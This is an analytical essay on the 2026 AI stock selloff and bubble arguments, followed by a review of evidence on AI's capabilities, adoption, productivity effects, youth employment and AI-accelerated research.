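### Revenue and circular deals

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. The AI laboratories that use the chips have also grown very fast. In a Foreign Affairs essay, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫* (2026), the investor Ruchir Sharma estimates that AI companies' revenue is three times what internet, cloud and mobile-app companies had at a similar stage. But in early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue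 targets for the fourth quarter.

Some of this revenue comes from money that suppliers invested in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the maker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, although no cash has come in from outside. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $3 billion for a stake in the laboratory. That stake could end up worth more than $10 billion or nothing, depending on how much the laboratory's customers pay.

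Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The ECB's vice-president writes in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and report a gain when its value rises, so some of the profits that seem to justify their high share prices come from the rising price of Anthropic's shares.

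Ordinary accounting also makes profits look better while spending is growing. Suppose a cloud company pays $6 billion for chips that cost $2 billion to make. The chip maker records a $4 billion profit at once, but the cloud company spreads its cost over six years, at $1 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $3 billion, even if nobody uses the chips. If the cloud company then buys no more, their combined profit is $1 billion lower in each of the next five years than without the deal. This accounting is proper, but it makes profits during an investment boom a poor guide to profits afterwards.

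### Why fast-ageing chips matter

Unlike railway track and optical fibre, AI chips become outdated within a few years, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. The table shows how much an owner would have to earn each year, after running costs, to make a 10 per cent annual return on $100 billion.

| | Asset lasts 5 years | Asset lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Customers come at once | $26 billion | $11 billion |
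| Customers come three years late | $77 billion | $15 billion |

A three-year delay raises the income needed from the long-lived asset by about two fifths but almost triples the income needed from the chips, because they have only two years left to earn it. Companies that invest in chips therefore need to be right about when demand will arrive as well as how large it will be. The ECB also warns of loans that last longer than the assets they paid for. A company that borrows for ten years to buy chips that last five will still be repaying the loan when it needs to buy the next set.

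Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will stay useful. Owners can move old chips to easier work, and a data centre's building and power connection last much longer than its chips. A short chip life also has an advantage if companies build too much and then stop, because the surplus chips will be obsolete within a few years, whereas surplus fibre can hold prices down for much longer.

### The fall in autumn 2026

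Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October 2026, when the company was worth about $5.7 trillion. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5 per cent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell much less.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite compared with early October | What happened |
|---|---|---|
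| 5 November | 11.9% lower | AI shares fell two days after Americans voted to restrict data centres |
| 20 November | 17.9% lower | End of the index's worst week since 2020 |
| 1 December | About 10% lower | AI shares continued to recover |
| 4 December | About 12% lower | Reports of a delayed filing at Nvidia and weak revenue at OpenAI |

The first big fall came on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent and the chip maker AMD lost 17.3 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

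Investors hoped that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, would restore confidence when it joined the stock market on 19 November in the largest share offering ever. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares reached $115.10 soon after trading began but closed at $88.91 the next day, when Nvidia fell 14 per cent despite strong results. Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Anyone who had judged investors' confidence in AI by that first week would soon have had to change their mind.

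AI shares were still recovering on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but the recovery had ended by 4 December. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4 per cent to 24,187 that day, and Oracle, a software company that has invested heavily in data centres, fell to its lowest share price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Nvidia was down 8.1 per cent and CoreWeave 12 per cent during trading, yet more S&P 500 shares were rising than falling, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

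### Several causes at once

Several other things went wrong at the same time, so the fall does not clearly show whether AI shares were too expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a personal scandal that raised questions of national security. On 20 November, Reuters reported that American regulators were investigating the company's accounting. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the share price jumped. An investor could have sold Nvidia because of the scandal, the resignation or the investigation without changing their mind about AI.

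The American government's ten-year borrowing rate also rose, from 4.84 per cent on 5 November to 5.08 per cent on 2 December, according to Stanciuc and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). When safe bonds pay more, investors usually require a higher return from shares. In the Gordon growth model, if the required return is 10 per cent and growth is 7 per cent, adding a quarter of a percentage point to the required return lowers a share's value by about 8 per cent. Rates can therefore explain a noticeable fall, but not the loss of almost half of Nvidia's value. On 5 November rates fell, and the Nasdaq still had one of its worst days of the year.

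The votes against data centres could hurt AI companies by making it harder to build them. But the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 3 per cent on the day after the election and fell only on the day after that, so the votes may not have caused the fall. Investors may have taken a day to consider how politicians would respond, or the newspapers may have picked the most obvious explanation.

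Gutierrez and Ready's test, which compares prices with profits, also gives a mixed result. Nvidia's price fell while its revenue was doubling and it was raising its 2027 forecast. Investors may have begun to require a higher return, or they may have stopped believing the growth would last. OpenAI's missed targets suggest weaker demand, although a company can miss an ambitious target and still grow quickly.

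### The four factors applied to AI

Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors do not depend on how prices moved in the autumn. In October 2025, Goldfarb told Wired magazine that AI had all four and scored 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. The evidence is stronger for some factors than for others.

It is very uncertain whether the profits will go to chip makers, cloud companies, AI laboratories or the businesses that use their products. Landymore reports that some business customers, shocked by the cost of leading models, have set spending limits or begun to use cheaper Chinese models for part of their work. The ECB also said that competition from cheaper models could upset profit expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Cheap models would benefit users but hurt investors who paid a high price for a laboratory because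 they expected it to charge more. Those investors would have made the alchemist's error that Nordhaus described.

The public can now more easily buy shares in companies focused on AI. Deutsche Bank noted in an earlier report that the unprofitable companies at the leading edge of AI were still private, so the public could mostly invest in AI through companies with other large businesses. Anthropic's share offering changed that, but fewer than 6 per cent of its shares were on sale, so its early price reflected the views of a small group of buyers, as the prices of internet companies did before their lockups ended.

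The story is also easy to believe because anyone with a phone can try AI. Sharma reports that about 30 per cent of Americans use it. Some companies have promised far more than current evidence supports. When SpaceX went public in 2026 as both a rocket and an AI company, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors it would bring in $1 trillion a year before the end of the decade.

There is less evidence about novices. The total value of South Korean shares rose from $1.5 trillion in early 2025 to more than $5 trillion by the summer of 2026, and Sharma writes that some individual investors there made more in those 18 months than in their whole lives before. This shows that amateurs shared in the large gains, but not whether they influenced prices more than professionals did. The largest AI spenders are experienced companies, though even they could count as novices under Goldfarb and Kirsch's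 broad definition because the business is so new.

A perfect score doesn't show when a bust will come. Goldfarb already saw a bubble forming in machine learning in 2019, and investors who bought Nvidia shares then and kept them were still far ahead after the autumn decline.

### Deutsche Bank's 19 technologies

In a study published around the start of December 2026, Deutsche Bank compared AI with 19 technologies from the past 200 years, including railways, electricity and semiconductors. The bank looked for five signs that shares in a new technology were near their peak and found three of them in AI, according to 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近* (2026).

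| Sign | Present in AI? |
|---|---|
| Leading shares in the technology doubled in two years | Yes |
| They beat other shares by at least 50 per cent over that time | Yes |
| Share prices relative to long-run average earnings are more than 1.5 times their 20-year average | Yes |
| An index that gives large companies more weight beat one that treats all companies equally by 25 per cent in two years | No |
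| The number of leading shares in the technology doubled in three years | No |

In past cycles with three signs, the median fall in shares from peak to trough was 67 per cent, enough to undo a tripling in price. However, this figure doesn't measure how often a fall followed, and few of the 19 technologies can have had exactly three signs. The second sign is also fairly weak on its own. In the industries that Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied, only a fifth of those that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed within two years.

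The bank also found that shares in earlier information technologies usually built up a lead over the market that peaked about 5.4 years after the technology's launch. They typically lost half of that lead between the fifth year and the tenth. If AI shares followed this pattern from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their lead would peak in the spring of 2028. But as with Perez's revolutions, the answer depends on the starting date. If the launch was instead the neural network that won the photograph-labelling contest in 2012, the lead should have peaked in about 2018.

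Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, reports that the analysts saw no reason to panic. Earlier shake-outs mostly followed a recession or a shortage of funding, which the analysts considered unlikely in the near future, and few AI companies had so far gone bankrupt or been forced to sell themselves. They also warned that a technology and its shares can develop at different speeds, so AI might be at an early stage as a technology but a late one as an investment.

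### The case that it is a bubble

Gary Gensler, who used to run the US Securities and Exchange Commission and now teaches at MIT, told CNN in November, "It's already a bubble." He argued from history that when a new technology attracts heavy investment, the investment eventually levels off and then shrinks. He would not say when this would happen or how severe it would be. The pattern is real, but it does not show that shares are too expensive, because a sensible buyer would expect spending to slow eventually and allow for that in the price.

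Sharma published a more detailed argument a week after Nvidia's peak. He looks for four excesses: prices that are too high, too many people holding the shares, too much investment and too much borrowing. He finds all four in AI, although he considers the technology one of the most important in a century. Spending on data-centre construction grew by about 50 per cent over the past year, while all other American construction shrank by 5 per cent. He expected rising interest rates in the bond market to end the boom, because companies that depend on borrowing could no longer expand.

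Rates did rise and AI shares fell, but as Fama would point out, one successful warning is weak evidence of skill. Sharma also overstates how unusual the boom is when he writes that markets have hardly ever depended so much on one industry. Deutsche Bank found that AI-related companies make up about 30 per cent of the value of the 100 largest American companies, compared with nearly 80 per cent for railways at their height.

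His most ambitious claim concerns profits in general. By an accounting rule known as the Kalecki–Levy equation, the profits of all companies together equal

investment + government deficit + trade surplus + dividends − household saving

The American government's deficit is more than 6 per cent of GDP, and Sharma attributes more than half of company profits to it. If he is right, investors are paying high prices for profits that a smaller deficit would reduce. But the equation only adds up what happened, so it can't show what profits would have been if the government had borrowed less. Interest rates might then have been lower and private investment higher. The equation does confirm that an investment boom raises total profits while it lasts.

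Owen Lamont, a fund manager who has long studied bubbles, considers heavy sales of new shares one of the main signs of a bubble, and argued in 2025 that this sign was missing. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public. The ECB thinks such a wave of large offerings could mean the boom is in its late stages, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Share sales are one of the better signs, since they helped to predict which industry booms would crash. But AI laboratories also have an obvious need for the money.

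Krugman's comparison with the railway investors of the 1840s could hold even if AI satisfies its users and spreads as widely as its supporters expect, because competition could pass most of the gain to customers. Anthropic's share price gives an idea of how much investors would need to receive. If they require a return of 10 per cent a year and expect payouts to grow at 5 per cent a year for ever, a value of $1.5 trillion requires a payout of $75 billion next year. If the company pays nothing for ten years, the payout in the eleventh year has to be about $195 billion.

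### The case for the valuations

The best argument for the valuations is that the profits already exist. Deutsche Bank's *Artificial Intelligence*, a note its private bank wrote before the fall, argues that strong earnings, cash flow and healthy balance sheets set AI apart from past bubbles. The cash flow argument has since become less convincing, but even the ECB accepts that the hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations.

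If its latest quarter is typical of a year, Nvidia was worth about 12 times its yearly sales at its peak and about 6.5 times on 20 November. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the internet, was worth nearly 30 times its yearly sales in March 2000. On this measure, Nvidia's buyers were taking a much smaller gamble than Cisco's. But the comparison is weak because a supplier's sales can fall very quickly. If the hyperscalers bought half as many chips next year, Nvidia's price relative to sales would double even if its share price stayed the same.

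Defenders can reply that the hyperscalers have good reasons to keep buying. Their older businesses bring in large profits, so they can survive a mistake that would have ruined a telecom company in 2001. They can also slow down, and Richard Saperstein, an investment manager, told Reuters that less spending now would free up cash and make the boom last longer. Nvidia has said it will be more selective about supporting its customers. If its sales hold up when it does, fewer people will suspect that it was funding demand for its own products.

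The analyst Dan Ives called the November fall "panic driven" and blamed politics, interest rates and the trouble at Nvidia. He advised investors not to sell, because he thinks a great industrial change is just beginning. His explanation of the fall is reasonable, given how many things happened at once, but his advice assumes too readily that if AI is important, AI shares are worth holding.

A stronger argument for high prices is Pastor and Veronesi's, that a small chance of extreme growth can justify them. The sharp price swings of the autumn fit that argument, but excitable buyers could also have caused them. The bubble index built from newspaper articles is high, but this isn't evidence for either side, since journalists write about bubbles whenever prices are high and uncertain.

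### Evidence that could settle the argument

Over the next few years, several kinds of evidence should favour one side or the other.

| Evidence | If prices were reasonable | If buyers paid too much |
|---|---|---|
| Rent that customers pay for chips three or four years old | Covers the cost of buying them | Falls steeply when newer chips arrive |
| Sales to customers who received no money from suppliers | Keep growing fast | Are too small to replace the circular deals |
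| Hyperscalers' free cash flow | Recovers because AI revenue grows | Recovers only because they stop building |
| AI laboratories' profits, after the cost of developing new models | Grow towards what share prices implied | Stay small because rivals cut prices |

The first two could give an answer soonest. Chips bought in 2023 are already about three years old, so their owners know what customers will pay for them, although few publish it. Share prices will probably attract more attention than any of these, but they are less useful because a recession could cause another fall of 40 per cent and lower interest rates could lift them to a new record.

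Even disappointing profits would not prove there had been a bubble, so researchers will also need to know what buyers expected in 2026 and why. They should have better records than historians of the Railway Mania. For example, SpaceX's promise of $1 trillion a year has a date attached, and anyone can compare it with the company's present sales.

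## Is AI a lasting shift, on the evidence so far?

AI is probably a lasting shift in programming and mathematical research, but it is too early to tell for the economy as a whole. It is quickly becoming more capable and cheaper, and many people already use it at work. But most companies use it lightly if at all, and its effects on national productivity and employment have been small so far.

### Abilities and costs

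AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations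 of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians can check a proof no matter who produced it, so these results don't rest on a company's promises. But few jobs have such a clear test of success. Digital's expert system did a job that had one, configuring computers, so it was a poor guide to how other expert systems would perform.

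Progress has also been fast on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point difference came from the setup, so the scores don't measure the model's ability alone.

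The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is a 92 per cent fall in one year, more than the price of electric car batteries fell between 2010 and 2024. In Epoch's example, which is far from typical, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

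In past forecasts, falling costs were one of the better early signs of a lasting shift. But a lower cost per question may not lower a customer's total bill, because customers often move to the newest model and give it longer tasks. This may be why some businesses were shocked by their AI bills in 2026.

### How many people and firms use it

Between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Larger firms are more likely to use it, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the weighted share at 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent unweighted. By August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according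 to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*.

Surveys of individuals give a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41 per cent of respondents said they used generative AI for work. One possible reason for the higher figure is that some employees use chatbots without their managers' knowledge.

The growth rate is harder to establish because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen found that adoption under the old question grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Growth since then may have been slower than firms expected. Around the turn of the year, 22 per cent thought they would be using AI within six months, but by early May the share using it had not passed 20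 per cent.

These figures include firms that are only trying AI out. The Census question covers the previous two weeks, so a firm could count as a user if one employee asked a chatbot to draft a letter in that time. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms either do not use AI or do not use it very intensively.

Regular use and payment are better signs that people find AI valuable. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code largely on their own, rose from 20 to 40 per cent between March and October 2026 among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed. Anthropic also gave two free months of its own agent to some researchers who had not yet taken up coding agents, and 31 per cent paid for a subscription afterwards. That is fairly impressive for such a group, although most did not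 pay and Anthropic sells the product.

The revenue of the leading AI laboratories points the same way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that, excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But this does not show that each company was growing faster. Todd points out that Anthropic has grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. For example, if one company's sales start at $90 million and triple every year, and another's start at $10 million and grow tenfold, their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

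### Experiments with programmers and researchers

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and researchers have studied them most closely. In one early experiment, programmers built a very basic web server 56 per cent faster with AI, but most programming work is much more complex.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic trial, run for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw with even odds decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers described the tasks before the draw, so longer code alone could not make AI look productive.

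In a trial of a few expert developers working on software they knew unusually well, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and even after finishing they believed it had saved 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. The trial was too narrow to show that AI slowed programmers in general, but it does show that people can be badly wrong about whether a tool is saving them time. This weakens the evidence from the many surveys that simply ask them.

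METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

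METR considers the newer results unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Holding back tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on five of them and 60 per cent on the other five. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will show a saving of 10 per cent, although the average over all ten is 35 per cent. The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI had become more useful, but the original group had also been confident that it was saving them time. As with smartphones among teenagers,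 the spread of the technology made it harder to find a good comparison group.

Anthropic avoided this problem in an experiment with social scientists by recruiting people who were not yet using coding agents. It gave 400 of them free access and compared them with a control group. After six months, those with access had started 14 per cent more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers, though six months is a short time to finish a paper. Access also changed behaviour only modestly, since 34 per cent of those who had it used AI to clean data, against 25 per cent of the control group. The effect on those who did change how they worked could therefore be much larger than the average.

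The same study found that researchers who chose to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who did not, but the most productive researchers may simply have been the first to try them.

### From more code to more software

Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that AI made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached firms' output of software. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Colleagues have to check code before a company uses it, and with AI agents these reviews took longer and reviewers sent more work back for revision.

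If coding takes up a share c of the work and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − c + c/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding is 30 per cent of the work and becomes five times as fast. The project is then 1/(0.7 + 0.06), or about 1.3 times as fast. If reviews also grow by an amount equal to 10 per cent of the original work, the figure drops to about 1.16. Even instant coding could make the project only 1.43 times as fast if the rest of the work stayed the same.

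*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers. Individuals kept their gains, but review times, bugs and failures grew several times faster than the gains. These problems could fade as companies learn to review AI's work, or they could mean that some of the extra code was not worth writing.

### The national figures

AI has had little visible effect on American productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of an effect "debatable and not large", although he believes a small increase has begun. Carollo and colleagues also think the effect has been small, and attribute most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that came before generative AI spread.

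Spending on data centres has to be considered separately, because building one adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman estimates that the building boom had raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but most of the equipment was imported. Including the extra spending by shareholders who had become richer brings the total effect to 0.6 per cent. Furman used a Federal Reserve model of the economy and left out any productivity gains from AI, so his estimates measure how much the boom has stimulated demand and can't show whether the technology works.

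AI tools could be useful without having a visible effect on national data at this stage. If 40 per cent of workers each became 3 per cent more productive over three years, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That growth rate often varies by more than this for other reasons. As in the productivity J-curve, companies may also be spending time on training and redesign that has yet to raise output.

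Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a bet between two economists. Erik Brynjolfsson predicts that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year from 2020 to 2029. Robert Gordon, who thinks the main gains from computers have already come, predicts that it won't. The bet has a clear rule and a fixed date, unlike most forecasts about AI. But if Carollo and colleagues are right about the recent rise, Brynjolfsson could win largely for reasons unrelated to AI.

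### Young workers

AI has not caused widespread job losses, but it may be making some first jobs harder to get. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

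Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. That left their employment in the exposed occupations about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

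The gap has widened, though less than the headlines suggest. Early versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and then 16 per cent, after adjusting for changes in hiring at each firm. The 19 per cent figure doesn't include that adjustment, and without it the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some differences in trend began before ChatGPT. They add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the estimates adjusted for firms' hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

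Other studies have found very little change. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time but had no measurable effect on their earnings or hours. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale found no clear disruption in the mix of American jobs in 2025.

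These findings may all be right. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 3 per cent of a workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 0.6 per cent, which would be easy to miss. The Danish study also covered a different country and ended earlier, when AI was less capable. But even if AI did reduce hiring, this would not prove that it was doing the work. Hype may lead a company's managers to stop recruiting because they expect AI to replace junior staff, and they may start again if the tools disappoint them.

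### Two arguments for slow or small effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can move only as fast as people, companies and laws can change. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable, which a high test score does not provide.

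They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The delays in reviewing code fit this argument well. The rapid growth in regular use among social scientists fits it less well, though social scientists are unusually free to choose their own tools. AI's success in mathematics is only weak evidence against the thesis, which is mainly about adoption.

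Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects small effects for a different reason. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.66 per cent over ten years. The calculation has three parts. AI could affect about 20 per cent of work tasks, companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those, and each would then cost about 14.4 per cent less:

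0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The last figure comes from experiments in which AI cut labour costs by about 27 per cent, and it is adjusted because labour is only part of the cost of production.

The method is sound, but its numbers are based on the AI of about 2023. As AI gets cheaper, companies should find it profitable for more than 23 per cent of the tasks it can do. If they used it for all those tasks, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. If AI could also affect twice as many tasks, the gain would be 5.8 per cent, or a little under 0.6 percentage points a year. That is substantial, but American factories improved by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. For gains on that scale, AI would have to cut costs much further or help people to invent things, which the calculation leaves out.

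### AI that speeds up its own development

Some observers expect much faster change because AI is now helping to build better AI. The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026, which examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

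The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check all of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

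A rise in code output can overstate the rise in progress. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output would mean for AI researchers who used to spend half their time coding. In a simple model where coding and other work contribute equally, their productivity would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would rise only fourfold, and productivity would rise by a factor of √4, or 2.

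Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

up to a constant. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but doubling the labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. Once he allows for extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. One could still credit AI with part of the rest, since it gave Anthropic the reason to buy the computers. For forecasting, however, the difference matters. If progress depends heavily on computing, a shortage of chips, electricity or money would slow it even if AI did all the researchers' work.

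Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the more dramatic forecast. He thinks that if the trend simply continued, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI builds a better one, would arrive in less than a year, and he notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. He also accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. At least one well-informed forecaster had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, so recent errors have not all been overestimates. But Mowshowitz's forecast extends a short and uncertain trend into conditions that nobody has observed.

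Faster AI research would not immediately produce widespread economic change. A laboratory can adopt its own model the day it is ready, but a hospital or bank has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most of the economy while Mowshowitz is right about the laboratories. They disagree most about how much of this adoption work AI will eventually be able to do.

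### Could AI avoid electricity's long delay?

AI is in some ways easier to adopt than the electric motor was. To benefit from motors, manufacturers had to rearrange or replace factories that still worked. AI reaches most users through computers and networks they already have, so companies have less to replace. AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects a new system to an old one.

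AI also faces other obstacles that earlier technologies faced. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) compared AI with the dynamo, whose benefits also depended on redesigning the work. A software company that generates code with AI but keeps its old review process has not redesigned the work. In American manufacturing, older forms of AI caused the largest early losses at the oldest plants, so reorganising still causes losses even with computers.

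Electric motors supplied only 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, well over a decade after their introduction. The nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working hours, and the 2024 estimate of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent is no higher, although AI got there much sooner. About a fifth of American firms were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, but that figure includes any firm that uses AI at all, so it is not comparable with electricity's share of factory power. AI's faster start does not show how long the rest of its adoption will take.

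Software companies should provide the earliest evidence, because they know the technology well, face few regulations and can change their procedures quickly. If their review times fall and they release more working software, a delay of a few years looks plausible for similar office work. If they are still struggling with reviews after several more years, other industries will probably take longer.

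### AI as a general purpose technology

Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to have all three properties of a general purpose technology. The table applies Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's version of these properties more strictly. It also includes the economy-wide effect that would confirm a lasting shift in production.

| Criterion | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps improving | Mathematical proofs, higher test scores, costs falling about 13-fold a year | Met |
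| Many industries use it | About a fifth of American firms, many of them lightly | Partly met |
| It makes research in other fields more productive | Strong in mathematics and software; more projects but no more papers in the social science trial | Met in some fields |
| It raises productivity across the economy | Small and disputed signs | Undecided |

Failing to meet the last criterion by 2026 is weak evidence against AI, since electricity would have failed it for decades. The results in mathematics and the growth in paid use are much better evidence than there ever was for the metaverse or expert systems, but they come from fields where people can check AI's work or choose their own tools. Large gains in a field such as health care or construction would show that AI is useful more widely.

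A crash in AI investment would not remove the technology. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with suitable computers could keep running those models even if the developer went bankrupt. But in March 2026 fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who used AI used such models, according to polling that Carollo and colleagues cite. A crash would do more harm to AI's improvement, the criterion it meets most clearly. Training a single leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, and progress would probably slow if nobody would pay for them.
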